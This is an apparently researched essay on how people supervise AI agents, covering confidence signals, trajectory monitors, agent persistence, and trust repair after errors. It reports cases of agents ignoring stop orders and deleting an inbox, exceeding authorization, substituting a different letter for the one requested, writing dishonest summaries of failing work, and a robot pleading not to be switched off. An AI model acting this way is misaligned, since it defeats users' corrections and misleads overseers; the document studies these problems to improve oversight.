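A supervisor who uses an agent's confidence to choose which runs to inspect will find more failures if she waits until the runs end, according to a rough calculation from the averages that Li and colleagues report. At their average failure rate, 62 of 100 runs will fail. If she inspects every run with confidence below 80% at the halfway point, she will inspect about 57 runs and find 38 of the failures, compared with 35 if she chose 57 runs at random. If she waits until the end and inspects every run below 90%, she will inspect about 54 runs and find 47 failures.

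Confidence is therefore least informative when stepping in would save the most work. This may not matter much for web research, because a failed search wastes only time and money. Li and colleagues found that restarting a run when the final answer had low confidence worked better than making the agent reconsider whenever its confidence dropped mid-run, and took a similar number of steps. But waiting until the end is a poor policy when the agent changes things as it works. In the billing job, the agent would already have emailed the invoices by the time it gave its most informative score.

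### Estimates that don't rely on the agent's word

An outside observer may notice that an agent is in trouble before the agent's own confidence reflects it. Li and colleagues had one model read another's unfinished BrowseComp runs and look for warning signs such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through, this monitor had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the searching agent's own confidence. At the end, the agent's confidence did better, with 0.93 compared with the monitor's 0.81. A person reading the trace could look for the same signs, though the test used only one pair of models.

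*Holistic Trajectory Calibration* estimates success from features of the whole run. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, start from the probability that the model gave to each token, or piece of text, that it produced. They reduce these probabilities to 48 numbers that describe how certainty changed between steps, how much it varied within a step, how it looked at the beginning and end, and how long the run was. A logistic regression then turns the numbers into a probability of success:

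confidence = 1/(1 + e^−(*w*·*x* + *b*)).

Here *x* is the list of 48 numbers, *w* is the list of their weights and *b* is a constant. The method learns *w* and *b* from earlier runs with known outcomes, and a few hundred are enough. The researchers tested it on eight benchmarks of factual questions, reasoning and general assistant tasks, with six models including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

| Benchmark | ECE: stated confidence | ECE: whole-run estimate | AUROC: stated confidence | AUROC: whole-run estimate |
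|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, the method removed nearly all of the calibration error but hardly improved discrimination, meaning how well the estimates separated successes from failures. It could have achieved most of that reduction in error by learning that agents usually fail these questions and lowering every estimate. The method also needs examples from similar work. When the researchers trained it on another reasoning benchmark and applied it to Humanity's Last Exam, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.504.

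Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, look for signs of success inside the model instead. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers that represent what it has read and what it is about to write. One of their methods measures how much these representations change as the agent goes from the task to its reasoning, an action and the resulting feedback. The other averages the representations from the end of each action over the run and compresses the average to 64 numbers. Both methods use logistic regression to learn which patterns accompany success.

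The tests covered three models with 6.7 to 14 billion parameters on command-line, database and Python tasks of up to ten turns. In all nine combinations of model and task, the better of the two methods had a higher AUROC than the whole-run method, by 0.03 to 0.14. The best scores ranged from 0.70 to 0.84. Calibration did not improve consistently, and one of the simpler comparison methods had the lowest ECE in six of the nine cases. In one of those six, an estimate based only on average token probability had an ECE of 0.002 but an AUROC of 0.52, much like Agent A.

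Both studies made their estimates from complete runs, so neither has shown that its method can detect failure early enough for someone to step in. Mammen and colleagues argue that theirs could run after every action with almost no extra computation, but they did not test how early it would detect failure. The whole-run method also needs token probabilities, which not every provider supplies, and only someone with access to a model's internals can read its representations.

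### How far this applies to the strongest models

The models in these studies are older or smaller than the best ones available in late 2026. Rabanser and colleagues included models closer to these, testing 15 released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing a task. Calibration was noticeably better in the recent models. Discrimination improved on simulated customer service but not on GAIA, a set of research and file-handling tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors. Newer models are therefore less overconfident, but not consistently better at identifying their own failures.

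Judging a single step may be especially hard. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested how well eight models assess their own work as embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated space. The models were generally overconfident. Their confidence was also a less reliable sign of accuracy when they judged the effect of their latest step than when they judged their overall progress.

Earlier results may not hold for the newer model Anthropic released in November 2026, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Some evidence suggests that newer Claude models report failures more honestly. Digital Applied (2026), citing the system card for the earlier Claude Fable 5, describes a test in which models summarised a coding session with failing tests and missing features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5. If that carries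 over to ordinary use, confident reports should accompany far fewer visible failures. Honest reporting would help less with an error like the missing refunds, where every test passes and the agent has no failure to report.

An agent may also recognise a problem without acting on it. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on GPT-5.5 command-line tasks that it could not properly complete, such as recovering eleven records when only five had ever existed. The agent identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 tasks, but it also stopped, gave the correct reason and avoided inventing a result in only 26.

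## Agents that keep going and agents that argue back

The agent built on GPT-5.5 often recognised that it could not do its task properly and carried on anyway. Persistence describes how an agent acts when nobody stops it or when somebody tries to, while confidence and fluency describe how it writes. Persistence takes three forms, which interfere with different steps between an error and its correction.

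Most agents continue by default. The billing agent starts step 8 as soon as it finishes step 7, whether or not the developer has read anything. Nothing prompts her to look, and while she is away she misses the period when she could step in with little effort.

An agent can also *argue back*. Suppose the developer writes that the totals ignore refunds, and the agent replies that refunds belong in a separate module. By then she has already looked and recognised the error. The reply affects whether she acts on it, and may persuade her that there was no error.

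Finally, an agent can keep going after it is told to stop. The developer orders it to halt, but it goes on emailing invoices. She has looked, recognised the error and decided to act, but her order does not take effect in time.

### Approving first or objecting in time

Engineers often rank automation on a ten-level scale usually credited to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978). In the version printed in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999), a machine at level 5 carries out its suggestion only if the person approves. At level 6, it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. At level 7, it acts and then informs the person. A coding agent without approval prompts works at about level 7, since each progress message reports something it has already done.

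Suppose the developer leaves for a 40-minute meeting just before step 7. If the agent needs her approval for each step, it proposes the billing function and waits. She loses 40 minutes, but no later work depends on the wrong totals. If the agent goes ahead unless she objects, it has finished step 26 by the time she returns, and 19 later steps may need checking or redoing.

The advantage of approving first depends on what she does with the requests. Let *a* be the chance that she gives a step real attention and *d* the chance that attention exposes an error. Let *h* be the chance that she approves a step she has not attended to. When the agent needs an objection to stop, a faulty step goes ahead with probability

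1 − *ad*.

When the agent needs approval to continue, the probability is

*a*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *a*)*h*.

Requiring her approval first therefore lowers the probability that a faulty step goes ahead by (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*). With *a* at 20% and *d* at 50%, a faulty step goes ahead 90% of the time if she has to object to stop it. If she has to approve and never does so without looking, that falls to 10%, and most steps wait for her. If she approves everything by reflex, it is 90% again.

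The advantage also disappears when *a* is 100%. Someone who attends to every step lets the same errors through either way, because approval requests protect against her absence but don't make errors easier to recognise. (The requests may raise *a* by calling her back to the screen, which the formula leaves out.)

To step in, people first have to notice a problem. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descent scenarios with automation that needed their approval. Each scenario contained a conflict. Either the air traffic controller's instruction had incompatible goals, or the automation carried out the instruction inappropriately. The pilots often failed to notice the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so let the action through. When the conflict was in how the automation carried out an instruction, they were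 most likely to miss it if the automation did more than they expected.

Olson and Sarter blame poor feedback from the system and the pilots' difficulty predicting what it would do next. A developer who approves "write the billing function" has a similar problem if she can't foresee which files the agent will change. The experiment did not test automation that acted unless the pilots objected, so it does not show which arrangement leads to quicker corrections.

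In *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, respondents strongly favoured automation that waits for consent, most often because it kept them in control. Their preference shifted towards automation that acts by itself when time was short, workload was high or the task was not critical. People who hand a job to an agent to free up an hour are often busy and short of time, and may believe the job is not critical.

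When a machine keeps going by default, people also find it harder to decide to step in, because it may be about to fix the problem. Dekker and Woods gave four air traffic controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher a scenario set in a future where aircraft choose their own routes and controllers step in only for exceptions. In the scenario, an aircraft whose radio had failed was approaching other traffic at an unknown altitude. One controller wanted to take charge of every incoming aircraft, but others thought this would cause a scramble. The group considered narrower measures, agreed on none, and ended by asking whether they had to do anything.

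Dekker and Woods call this a double bind. Early on, a supervisor has too little evidence to justify stepping in, and later there is too little time for stepping in to help. They cite a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants, where supervisors let faults grow because they didn't know how their actions would interfere with the automatic correction. Experience may not resolve the dilemma, since someone who steps in early never finds out whether the problem would have occurred. The controllers' study was exploratory, with six people around a static radar picture and no time limit. Still, it offers a reason for late intervention other than trust or inattention, since the controllers were looking at the problem together and knew that something was wrong.

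### When the assistant resists a decision

An assistant that remembers earlier conversations may resist a user who changes her mind. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, calls this *relational schema lock-in*. The assistant puts its built-up picture of the user ahead of her current instruction, without her permission.

Yang tested how this affects people by having 360 participants manage an imaginary $10,000 investment in a startup. Each participant chose reasons for supporting the company and worked with an assistant on a letter recommending it to other investors. The lead investor then withdrew money, and the scenario led every participant to choose full withdrawal and ask the assistant for a cancellation letter. Yang had scripted all of the assistant's replies and randomly assigned each participant to one of six replies.

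| Assistant's response to the request | Participants | Sent a cancellation letter | Sent a suspension letter | Sent nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the letter | 60 | 88% | 0% | 12% |
| Reopened the decision, citing the participant's own main reason for investing | 62 | 47% | 0% | 53% |
| Reopened the decision without citing specific history | 60 | 55% | 0% | 45% |
| Asked whether the participant wanted its view first | 61 | 61% | 0% | 39% |
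| Openly resisted, citing the shared history | 57 | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Wrote a letter that only suspended the investment | 60 | 12% | 75% | 13% |

When the assistant resisted, participants needed only to repeat the instruction to get the letter they had asked for, but many did not. An offer from the assistant to give its view reduced how often people sent the letter about as much as open resistance did. Over half of the people who got this offer accepted, so they heard arguments too, but some of the drop may have come from having to ask twice. Citing the participant's own earlier reasons made no detectable difference to a challenge's effect.

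The substituted letter, by contrast, appeared in full in the chat with nothing to mark it as different from the request, and three-quarters of the participants sent it. They rated this assistant as no more inclined to question their decision than the one that complied. Of the 45 who sent the suspension letter, 11 said afterwards that their final choice was to cancel. An agent that responds to a correction this way creates a new silent error, which the user is unlikely to look for because she thinks she has just dealt with the problem.

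The experiment probably overstates how easily a supervisor would give way. The decision to cancel came from the script, so participants had less reason to insist on it than a developer who has found a bug in her own code. Even with the compliant assistant, 43% of participants ended up preferring suspension. Participants also chose among fixed options and could not edit the letter themselves. Yang excluded 125 sessions from a period of technical trouble, though including them hardly changes the results. Most importantly for the question of delay, the study recorded whether people carried out the decision but not how long they hesitated.

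Real models sometimes resist in this way. In another of Yang's tests, six models each discussed a dismissed employee with a simulated executive for ten rounds. The executive then asked for a message that went against the position built up in the conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 delivered the message in 4 of 45 runs and GPT-5.5 in all 45. When five of the models got the same requests without the earlier conversation, they fulfilled all 130. In a further test, a founder who had planned to take a company public decided to keep it private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses did this cleanly, while 36 announced a pause or delay instead. Newer models may behave differently, and the executive in the first test gave no reason for the change, whereas a real user might give one.

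Hesitation was also fairly harmless in the experiment with people, because nothing was sent until they pressed a button. A working agent, however, may continue while the user considers its objection. At two minutes a step, it would complete five more steps using the wrong totals during a ten-minute argument about refunds. If the agent paused first, the argument would only delay the work by ten minutes.

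### Robots that object and robots that people follow

The most direct measurement of delay comes from *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interaction partners from switching the robot off?* (Horstmann et al., 2018). In this study, 85 people interacted with a small humanoid robot and could then choose whether to switch it off. The robot begged about half of them not to. Of the 43 people who heard this plea, 13 left the robot on, and the others took about twice as long to switch it off as people whose robot stayed silent.

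This shows that a machine's objection can prevent or delay an intervention. But the robot had made no error and leaving it on did no harm, so giving in was not overreliance. The plea was also emotional, unlike a coding agent's defence of its design. The analysts who switched sides after an agent argued with them at least had a technical case to consider.

A better-known experiment, reported in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette et al., 2016), put people in apparent danger. A robot guided participants through a building to a room. An alarm then sounded and artificial smoke filled the corridor. The robot pointed towards an unfamiliar exit, although participants could have left the way they came in. All 26 followed the robot, including the half who had seen it navigate badly minutes earlier. In small follow-up tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible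 exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had entered.

People in this experiment followed a robot that had recently failed in front of them, so a good record doesn't easily explain why they followed it. The experiment is weaker evidence about persistence, because nobody told the robot it was wrong and no comparison group saw a robot that gave its direction once and then stopped. The participants also had to decide quickly in an unfamiliar building, and may have assumed that the university would not let its robot lead them into danger. A developer reading code at her own desk has more time and knows more about the work.

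### When a stop has no effect

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment and safety research at Meta, let an autonomous assistant called OpenClaw work on her email. She had told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her inbox and continued after she told it to stop. Ahmed (2026) reports in Fortune's *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it. There she ended the programs by hand, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

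Yue noticed the error as it happened and immediately did everything she could to stop it, so her case is not evidence that people are unwilling to step in. Two safeguards failed: her instruction to ask first and her means of stopping the agent remotely. The instruction probably failed because her inbox was so large. When a long session reaches the limit of what a model can process at once, the software compresses the earlier part, and Windows Central reports that her instruction was lost this way. But Futurism's *Safety Last* recounts that when she later asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, it said it did. An agent's account of its own lapse is weak evidence, so the cause remains somewhat uncertain.

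Whatever the cause, Yue's requirement that the agent get approval first existed only as an instruction that the model had to keep in its context and follow. If separate software had enforced it, the approval prompt would still have appeared after the session was compressed. Yue admitted that she had become overconfident after weeks of success with a small test inbox. That helps explain why she gave the agent access to her real email, but not why it kept deleting messages.

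Agents also exceed their instructions when nobody is trying to stop them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of agents overstepping. In one task, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, but not to post there. In one run, the agent gave the user the right fix but also posted sensitive code on the forum from the user's account. The software allowed such actions by design, and the agent could ask a simulated user questions.

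Agents crossed the limit in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across 24 combinations of model, reasoning effort and surrounding software. It was 19.1% among completed tasks. More reasoning effort made almost no difference overall.

Agents should overstep less often on ordinary errands than the one task in five that the researchers say users can expect, because the researchers based the test tasks on known failures and added pressures to overstep. In another respect the figure may be too low, because they counted only the forbidden actions they had listed in advance. The tasks also had a five-minute limit. The user was a language model with a nearly fixed script, so the study shows that agents cross limits but not whether people fail to enforce them. The researchers did not test whether an agent obeys an order to halt.

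One case does link overstepping to persistence. A user asked Gemini 3.8 Flash to find the current quarter's target figure in its workspace. The agent searched outside the workspace, read a private finance file there and continued until it ran out of steps. Overall, agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, its software, its reasoning effort and the subject of the task. But they did not assign consultation at random, so consulting the user may not have caused the lower rate.

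### What people would lose if agents gave up sooner

None of this evidence measures whether persistence weakens checking over long sessions, which is the argument's fourth premise. When an agent continues by default, a missed error does more harm, even if the user checks as often as before. Arguing back can keep people from carrying out a decision they have already announced, and in the robot experiment it slowed them down. An agent that keeps running after being told to stop overrides people who have already checked and acted. The evidence therefore better supports the claim that persistence makes intervention harder and less effective than the claim that it makes people less vigilant.

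A proper test would give people the same agent with the same planted errors, except that one version would pause for a reply between steps and the other would continue. The researchers would time each correction from the error and record when people looked. If both groups looked equally often but people corrected the continuing agent later, persistence would be harmful even without making anyone less careful.

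Any such drawback must be weighed against what persistence achieves. Most of the successful runs that Zhao and colleagues examined included a recovery from an error, and many would have failed if the agent had stopped at its first failed command. Suppose the billing agent meets six obstacles in its hour of work and the developer takes ten minutes to answer each question. The job takes two hours if the agent asks about every obstacle, but 80 minutes if it gets past four alone and asks about the other two.

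Arguing back can be useful too. Yang describes a programmer who told an assistant at the start of a project never to write complete code, because he wanted to learn the design himself. When he later asked for a complete class, the assistant refused, as he had authorised it to do, and he was delighted. An agent that gives in whenever its user objects would also abandon correct work when the user is mistaken. A supervisor therefore has reason to want the agent to object once, clearly, provided that it pauses while she considers the objection and then does what she decides.

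An agent that continues after an order to halt is much harder to defend. The best case for continuing is an operation that is dangerous to leave half done, such as moving a customer database to a new system. Even then, the agent could stop before the next irreversible action and tell the user what state the data is in.

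## Trust after a visible error, and what repairing it does

Once an agent has stopped, its user has to decide how far to rely on it when it starts again. The developer has just found that the billing totals ignore refunds, and the agent will probably apologise. She has learned something about the agent that she hadn't learned from its progress messages, so it would be sensible to check its next few steps more closely.

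*Trust* is a person's expectation that a system will do what she needs. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) follows Lee and See (2004) in separating trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour that trust guides but doesn't fully determine. The aim is to match trust to reliability, so that a user expects errors about as often as the system makes them.

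### How trust falls and recovers

In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot partner and rated their trust in it from 1 to 10 throughout. Halfway through the game, the robot declined a call for help, and average trust immediately fell from about 8 to about 4.5. Half of the players had read only that the robot was busy, and their trust had risen to 6.2 by the end of the game. The others had read that it first had to help someone leave the building. Their trust fell almost as far but recovered to 7.9.

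A fall in trust can also be too large. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) described *algorithm aversion*, in which people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. According to the summary in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), a few visible errors can lower trust more than the evidence justifies, and people then rely less even on an algorithm that is better than the alternative. A developer who gave up on a good agent after one bug would be making this mistake. This is a form of disuse, so not every loss of trust should be treated as good oversight.

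### Do people punish confident errors?

Algorithm aversion suggests an objection to the argument's first premise, that people read confidence as evidence of correct work. People who do so may also hold a confident error against whoever made it. An overconfident agent would then lose its influence once its user noticed such an error.

Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) found in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* that a visible error can hurt a confident witness's credibility more than an unconfident one's. In the experiment that the British Psychological Society describes, participants found a confident witness to a car accident more credible than an unconfident one until they learned that both had made a mistake about what they were doing earlier that day. After that, they found the unconfident witness more credible. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney conclude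 that people assume confidence is a valid cue when they have no other information, but override that assumption once they see how well a person's confidence matches their accuracy. In the experiments in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults discredited poorly calibrated informants, but children aged five and six did not.

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, found a similar reaction to AI. Participants saw 60 questions with invented premises, each with a simulated AI's answer and its confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement and immediately learned the result. Ordinarily the AI was right 70% of the time, and someone making the best possible use of its confidence would have judged about 91% of its answers correctly.

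One group saw only ordinary answers. Another saw ten ordinary answers, then five wrong ones with confidence of 70% or more, then 45 more ordinary ones. The first group bet 7 cents on average and judged 89% of the answers correctly, while the second bet 5 cents and judged 78% correctly. In a follow-up that varied the number of confident errors, a single one had no significant effect. People who saw five still bet less in the last 20 questions than people who saw none (5.3 cents compared with 6.8), although by then they judged the answers almost as well. Confident errors about maths also lowered bets on trivia, though by less.

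Participants bet on their own judgement of whether the AI was right or wrong, so a small bet may show that they felt unable to tell, rather than that they expected it to fail. Either way, they became more cautious, and the caution cost them money because the AI had gone back to normal. People who saw five right answers given with low confidence also earned less afterwards, at 4.2 cents per question, compared with 4.0 after the confident errors and 5.2 with no disruption.

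These results show that confidence can backfire, but perhaps only when an adviser states it. *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019) compared spoken confidence with nonverbal confidence. Meikle said in Harvard Business Review's *Research* (2018) that overconfident candidates who expressed their confidence nonverbally remained the most trusted, even after participants learned that this confidence was excessive. An agent has no posture or tone of voice, but a message such as "Charge totals complete" also conveys certainty without stating it. Nobody has tested whether users forgive an error more readily after that message than after "I'm certain the totals are right".

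A more important limit is that somebody has to expose the error. The experimenters told participants about the witnesses' mistakes, and the betting game revealed the right answer after every question. The developer learns about an error only if a test fails, a customer complains or she finds it herself.

### When nobody reveals the right answer

Jones and colleagues directly tested what happens without that information. Their participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be if shrunk to the same size. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The adviser was usually a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could.

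In the first four discussions, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often participants switched to the adviser's answer in that fifth discussion. "Feedback" means participants had learned the right answer after each earlier discussion.

| Experiment and final question | Adviser | Feedback | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
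|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: one they were unsure about | AI conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: one they were unsure about | AI conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: their surest correct answer | AI conversation | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: their surest correct answer | AI conversation | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 3: their surest correct answer | One-line AI hint | Yes | 25% | not tested | 6% |
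| 3: their surest correct answer | One-line AI hint | No | 19% | not tested | 16% |
| 4: one they were sure about, right or wrong | AI conversation | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4: one they were sure about, right or wrong | Another person | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

The third experiment, with 420 students, is the most useful for judging the objection, because the researchers assigned feedback at random and every switch was from a right answer to a wrong one. With feedback, participants followed the always-wrong assistant much less than the always-right one. Without feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded 48% of them, more than the always-right assistant did, though the difference could easily be due to chance. People therefore do follow an assistant less when it has a bad record, provided that they know about it.

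Feedback didn't stop people from accepting wrong answers. When an assistant with a perfect record made its first mistake, two-thirds of participants gave up a correct answer they had been about 95% sure of. Their trust was reasonable given what they had seen. In the first experiment, participants knew that the assistant had been wrong four times out of four, and they rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7 on average. Still, 61% accepted its next answer. They were unsure of their own answers to that question and may have thought a poor adviser was better than a guess.

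Across the third experiment, conversation was more persuasive than a bare hint (42% compared with 17%). But on the main measure, a good record helped hints about as much as it helped conversations. Jones and colleagues suggest that people learn how much to trust an assistant much as they learn the value of any other cue, and that its arguments add to its persuasiveness. If so, an articulate agent with a poor record could have as much influence as a terse one with a good record.

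In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded participants more often than human advisers did, 83% of the time compared with 65% across all five discussions. The gap was wider in the first discussion, before either had a track record. When the adviser disagreed with the participant in that discussion, GPT-5 persuaded them 83% of the time and human advisers 50%. A run of correct advice then raised GPT-5's success rate only to 90%, which was not a significant increase. Trust in the AI started high, and feedback mainly reduced it when the AI's record warranted less. The human advisers were other participants who often knew little about the question and wrote messages a quarter as long as GPT-5's, so the comparison is weak evidence about expert human advice.

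Participants without feedback noticed something wrong but didn't lose trust in the assistant. During the first four discussions of the third experiment, when an assistant disagreed with them, they accepted 81% of its true answers and 48% of its false ones. Yet those who had resisted false answers followed the assistant just as readily at the end. They may have been sure enough to keep their own answer without being sure that the assistant was unreliable. Similarly, a developer who rewrote an odd-looking line of code without finding out whether it was a bug would improve the program but learn little about the agent's reliability.

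Participants who said they knew a subject well answered questions about it more accurately, but the assistant persuaded them about as often as it persuaded other participants. People who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade.

The experiments probably overstate how often an ordinary assistant would mislead people, because its makers do not normally tell it to argue for falsehoods. Participants also had no money at stake, and they got either perfect feedback or none, whereas the developer learns only of visible errors.

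### Feedback that changes nothing visible

Even people who are told about every error may not visibly revise their opinion of an AI. In the original experiment by Biswas and colleagues, 240 people used the same simulated AI to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about images, completing ten trials of each task. On every trial, they decided whether to use the AI's answer, learned whether it was correct and then estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to be right in future.

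The researchers compared these estimates with those of an ideal learner. Suppose that she starts by expecting the AI to be right with probability *p₀*, and gives that expectation as much weight as *S* observed trials. After *c* correct answers and *f* failures, her estimate should be

(*S* · *p₀* + *c*)/(*S* + *c* + *f*).

If *p₀* is 80% and *S* is 10, one failure lowers the estimate to 8/11, or 73%, and one success raises it to 9/11, or 82%. Participants changed their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as much as they should have under this rule. Their estimates also partly carried over from one task to the next, although the AI's accuracy differed between tasks. Each extra 10 points in someone's estimate at the end of one task went with an extra 3 to 4 points at the start of the next.

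A group can average half the ideal change in different ways. If 100 people see that one failure, they could all lower their estimates from 80% to about 76%, or 50 could make the full change to 73% while the other 50 stay at 80%. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), a reanalysis of all 7,200 trials by the same researchers, found something closer to the second pattern. In 67.3% of trials, participants did not change their reported estimate. On a scale where 1 is the ideal response to feedback, they scored 0.49 overall and 0.95 in the trials where their estimates changed.

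The second figure partly reflects how the researchers selected the trials, since counting only the estimates that moved makes people look more responsive. An unchanged estimate also doesn't prove that someone failed to learn. The ideal change after a success may be only two points, and a participant may not bother to move a slider for so small a change. But the people who never changed their estimates in 30 trials had seen results that differed from their expectations as much as everyone else's did. Both groups started about 30 points from the AI's true accuracy. Those who never changed their estimates finished 29.5 points away on average, compared with 21.1 for the others.

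A user who learns of an error may therefore expect more errors and check more, expect more errors but carry on as before, or treat this one as an exception. Showing her the error is necessary for the objection to work, but may not be enough.

### Apology, explanation, promise and denial

An agent's words after an error can also affect how the user responds. *Trust repair* is anything a system says or does after an error to restore the user's willingness to rely on it. Researchers usually distinguish four verbal strategies, which the billing agent might use as follows.

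| Strategy | What the agent might write | What the developer can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | "Sorry, the totals left out refunds." | Nothing she didn't know |
| Explanation | "I read the charges table but not the refunds table." | Other steps that depend on refunds may be wrong too |
| Promise | "I'll include refunds from now on." | What later code should do, if the agent keeps its word |
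| Denial | "The totals are right. Refunds belong in a separate module." | That she and the agent disagree about the task |

After a single error, admitting it usually helps. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people solved six shape puzzles with a robot that failed in three of them. After some failures, the robot carried on as though nothing had happened. After others, it said that something might have gone wrong and asked the person to make any fixes needed. In a third condition, it named the fault, apologised and corrected anything left to correct.

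Average trust fell from 6.7 to 5.7 out of 7 after the robot's first failure. When the robot had misplaced a piece or failed to pick one up, people trusted it more if it admitted the problem. A vague admission did about as well as an exact diagnosis, even though the diagnosis came with a correction. When the robot had only frozen for 15 seconds, admitting it made no significant difference. Trust also didn't differ significantly between people who saw the robot repeat one kind of failure and people who saw three different kinds, though only 18 people saw the repeated kind.

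In *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025), 162 people generally preferred explanatory apologies from a chatbot to routine or sympathetic ones. They saw conversations in which the chatbot made a mistake and a fictional user, Alice, pointed it out, then chose between pairs of apologies. They favoured sympathy when the chatbot had made a sexist career suggestion, and had no clear preference when it had invented a reference. The study measured which apologies people liked, not how much they would rely on the chatbot afterwards. It covered only errors that Alice had already caught and the chatbot then corrected successfully.

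Explanations that blame something else have had mixed results. According to Webb and colleagues, Bai and Chen found that a robot that had strayed from its directions regained the most trust by blaming outside causes. Ashktorab and colleagues cite other research in which accepting responsibility preserved trust better. If blaming outside causes does work, that would be worrying for oversight, because it could work even if the explanation was false.

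Repair gets harder when errors recur. Esterwood and Robert tested all four strategies with a robot that kept making mistakes, and Webb and colleagues report that none restored trust to its original level. They add that trust may have had too little time to recover between mistakes. Promises are especially risky. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite one study in which a promise raised trust more than an explanation did, and another in which trust fell further after a broken promise than when the robot did not respond to its failure at all.

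### When a repair removes a useful warning

Most of this research treats recovered trust as a success, which is fair when the system deserves it. The firefighting robot was helping someone leave the building, so players who learned this and trusted it again were better informed. But a visible error is one of the few clear signs a user gets that an agent may be failing in ways she can't see. If an apology restores her reliance while the agent is as unreliable as before, the apology has led her to disregard a useful warning.

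The decision rule for checking shows how much a repair should count. Suppose the developer considers two explanations equally likely after finding the refund error. Either the error was an isolated slip and 4% of later steps will be faulty, or the agent misunderstood how the gym's data are organised and 20% will be. She therefore estimates a 12% chance that the next step is faulty, the average of the two rates, which is well above her 5% threshold for checking.

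Now the agent apologises. It would have apologised in either case, so the apology tells her nothing about which is true, and her estimate should stay at 12%. Suppose instead that it gives an explanation of a kind that accompanies 90% of slips and 30% of misunderstandings. The chance of a misunderstanding falls from 50% to 25%, and her estimate for the next step falls to

0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 4% = 8%.

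She should still check. Finally, suppose she uses the corrected code to recalculate last month's invoices, and they match the ones the gym has already sent. If this happens after 95% of slips and 5% of misunderstandings, the chance of a misunderstanding falls to 5% and her estimate to 4.8%. This is the first point at which she can reasonably check as little as she would after a confident message she had good reason to believe.

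The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a developer should respond differently to a warm apology and a successful test. The apology may reassure her enough to take her below her threshold for stepping in, even though it gives her no new evidence. She may then go back to her meeting while the agent builds the revenue report on the same misunderstanding. Refusing to use the agent even after many successful tests would be the opposite mistake, known as algorithm aversion, because she would be ignoring good evidence that it had improved.

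A good repair would help the user decide what to check next. Sample messages in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) show that even a detailed explanation can easily fail to do this. In one, a robot that has made a wrong delivery says that a smudge on its cameras caused the error, that a member of staff has cleaned the lens, and that the mistake won't happen again. The message does not mention that the robot may have made other wrong deliveries while the lens was dirty.

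The billing agent could write that it had never read the refunds table, that the revenue report and the invoices use the same totals, and that it has corrected the function but not yet recalculated either. It could also suggest a test that includes a refund. Such a message might lower her trust for a while, and it should until the checks pass. In the puzzle experiment, people trusted the robot that suspected a fault and left them to deal with it about as much as the one that diagnosed the fault itself, which offers some reassurance to makers of assistants who may worry that such a message would put users off.

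## Why checking weakens over a long session

In a session that seems to go well, the developer reads message after message reporting that a step is complete. She may read the thirtieth less carefully than the first. She may be tired of watching, or the messages may have become so familiar that she no longer takes them in. She may also have decided that an agent with such a good record needs less checking.

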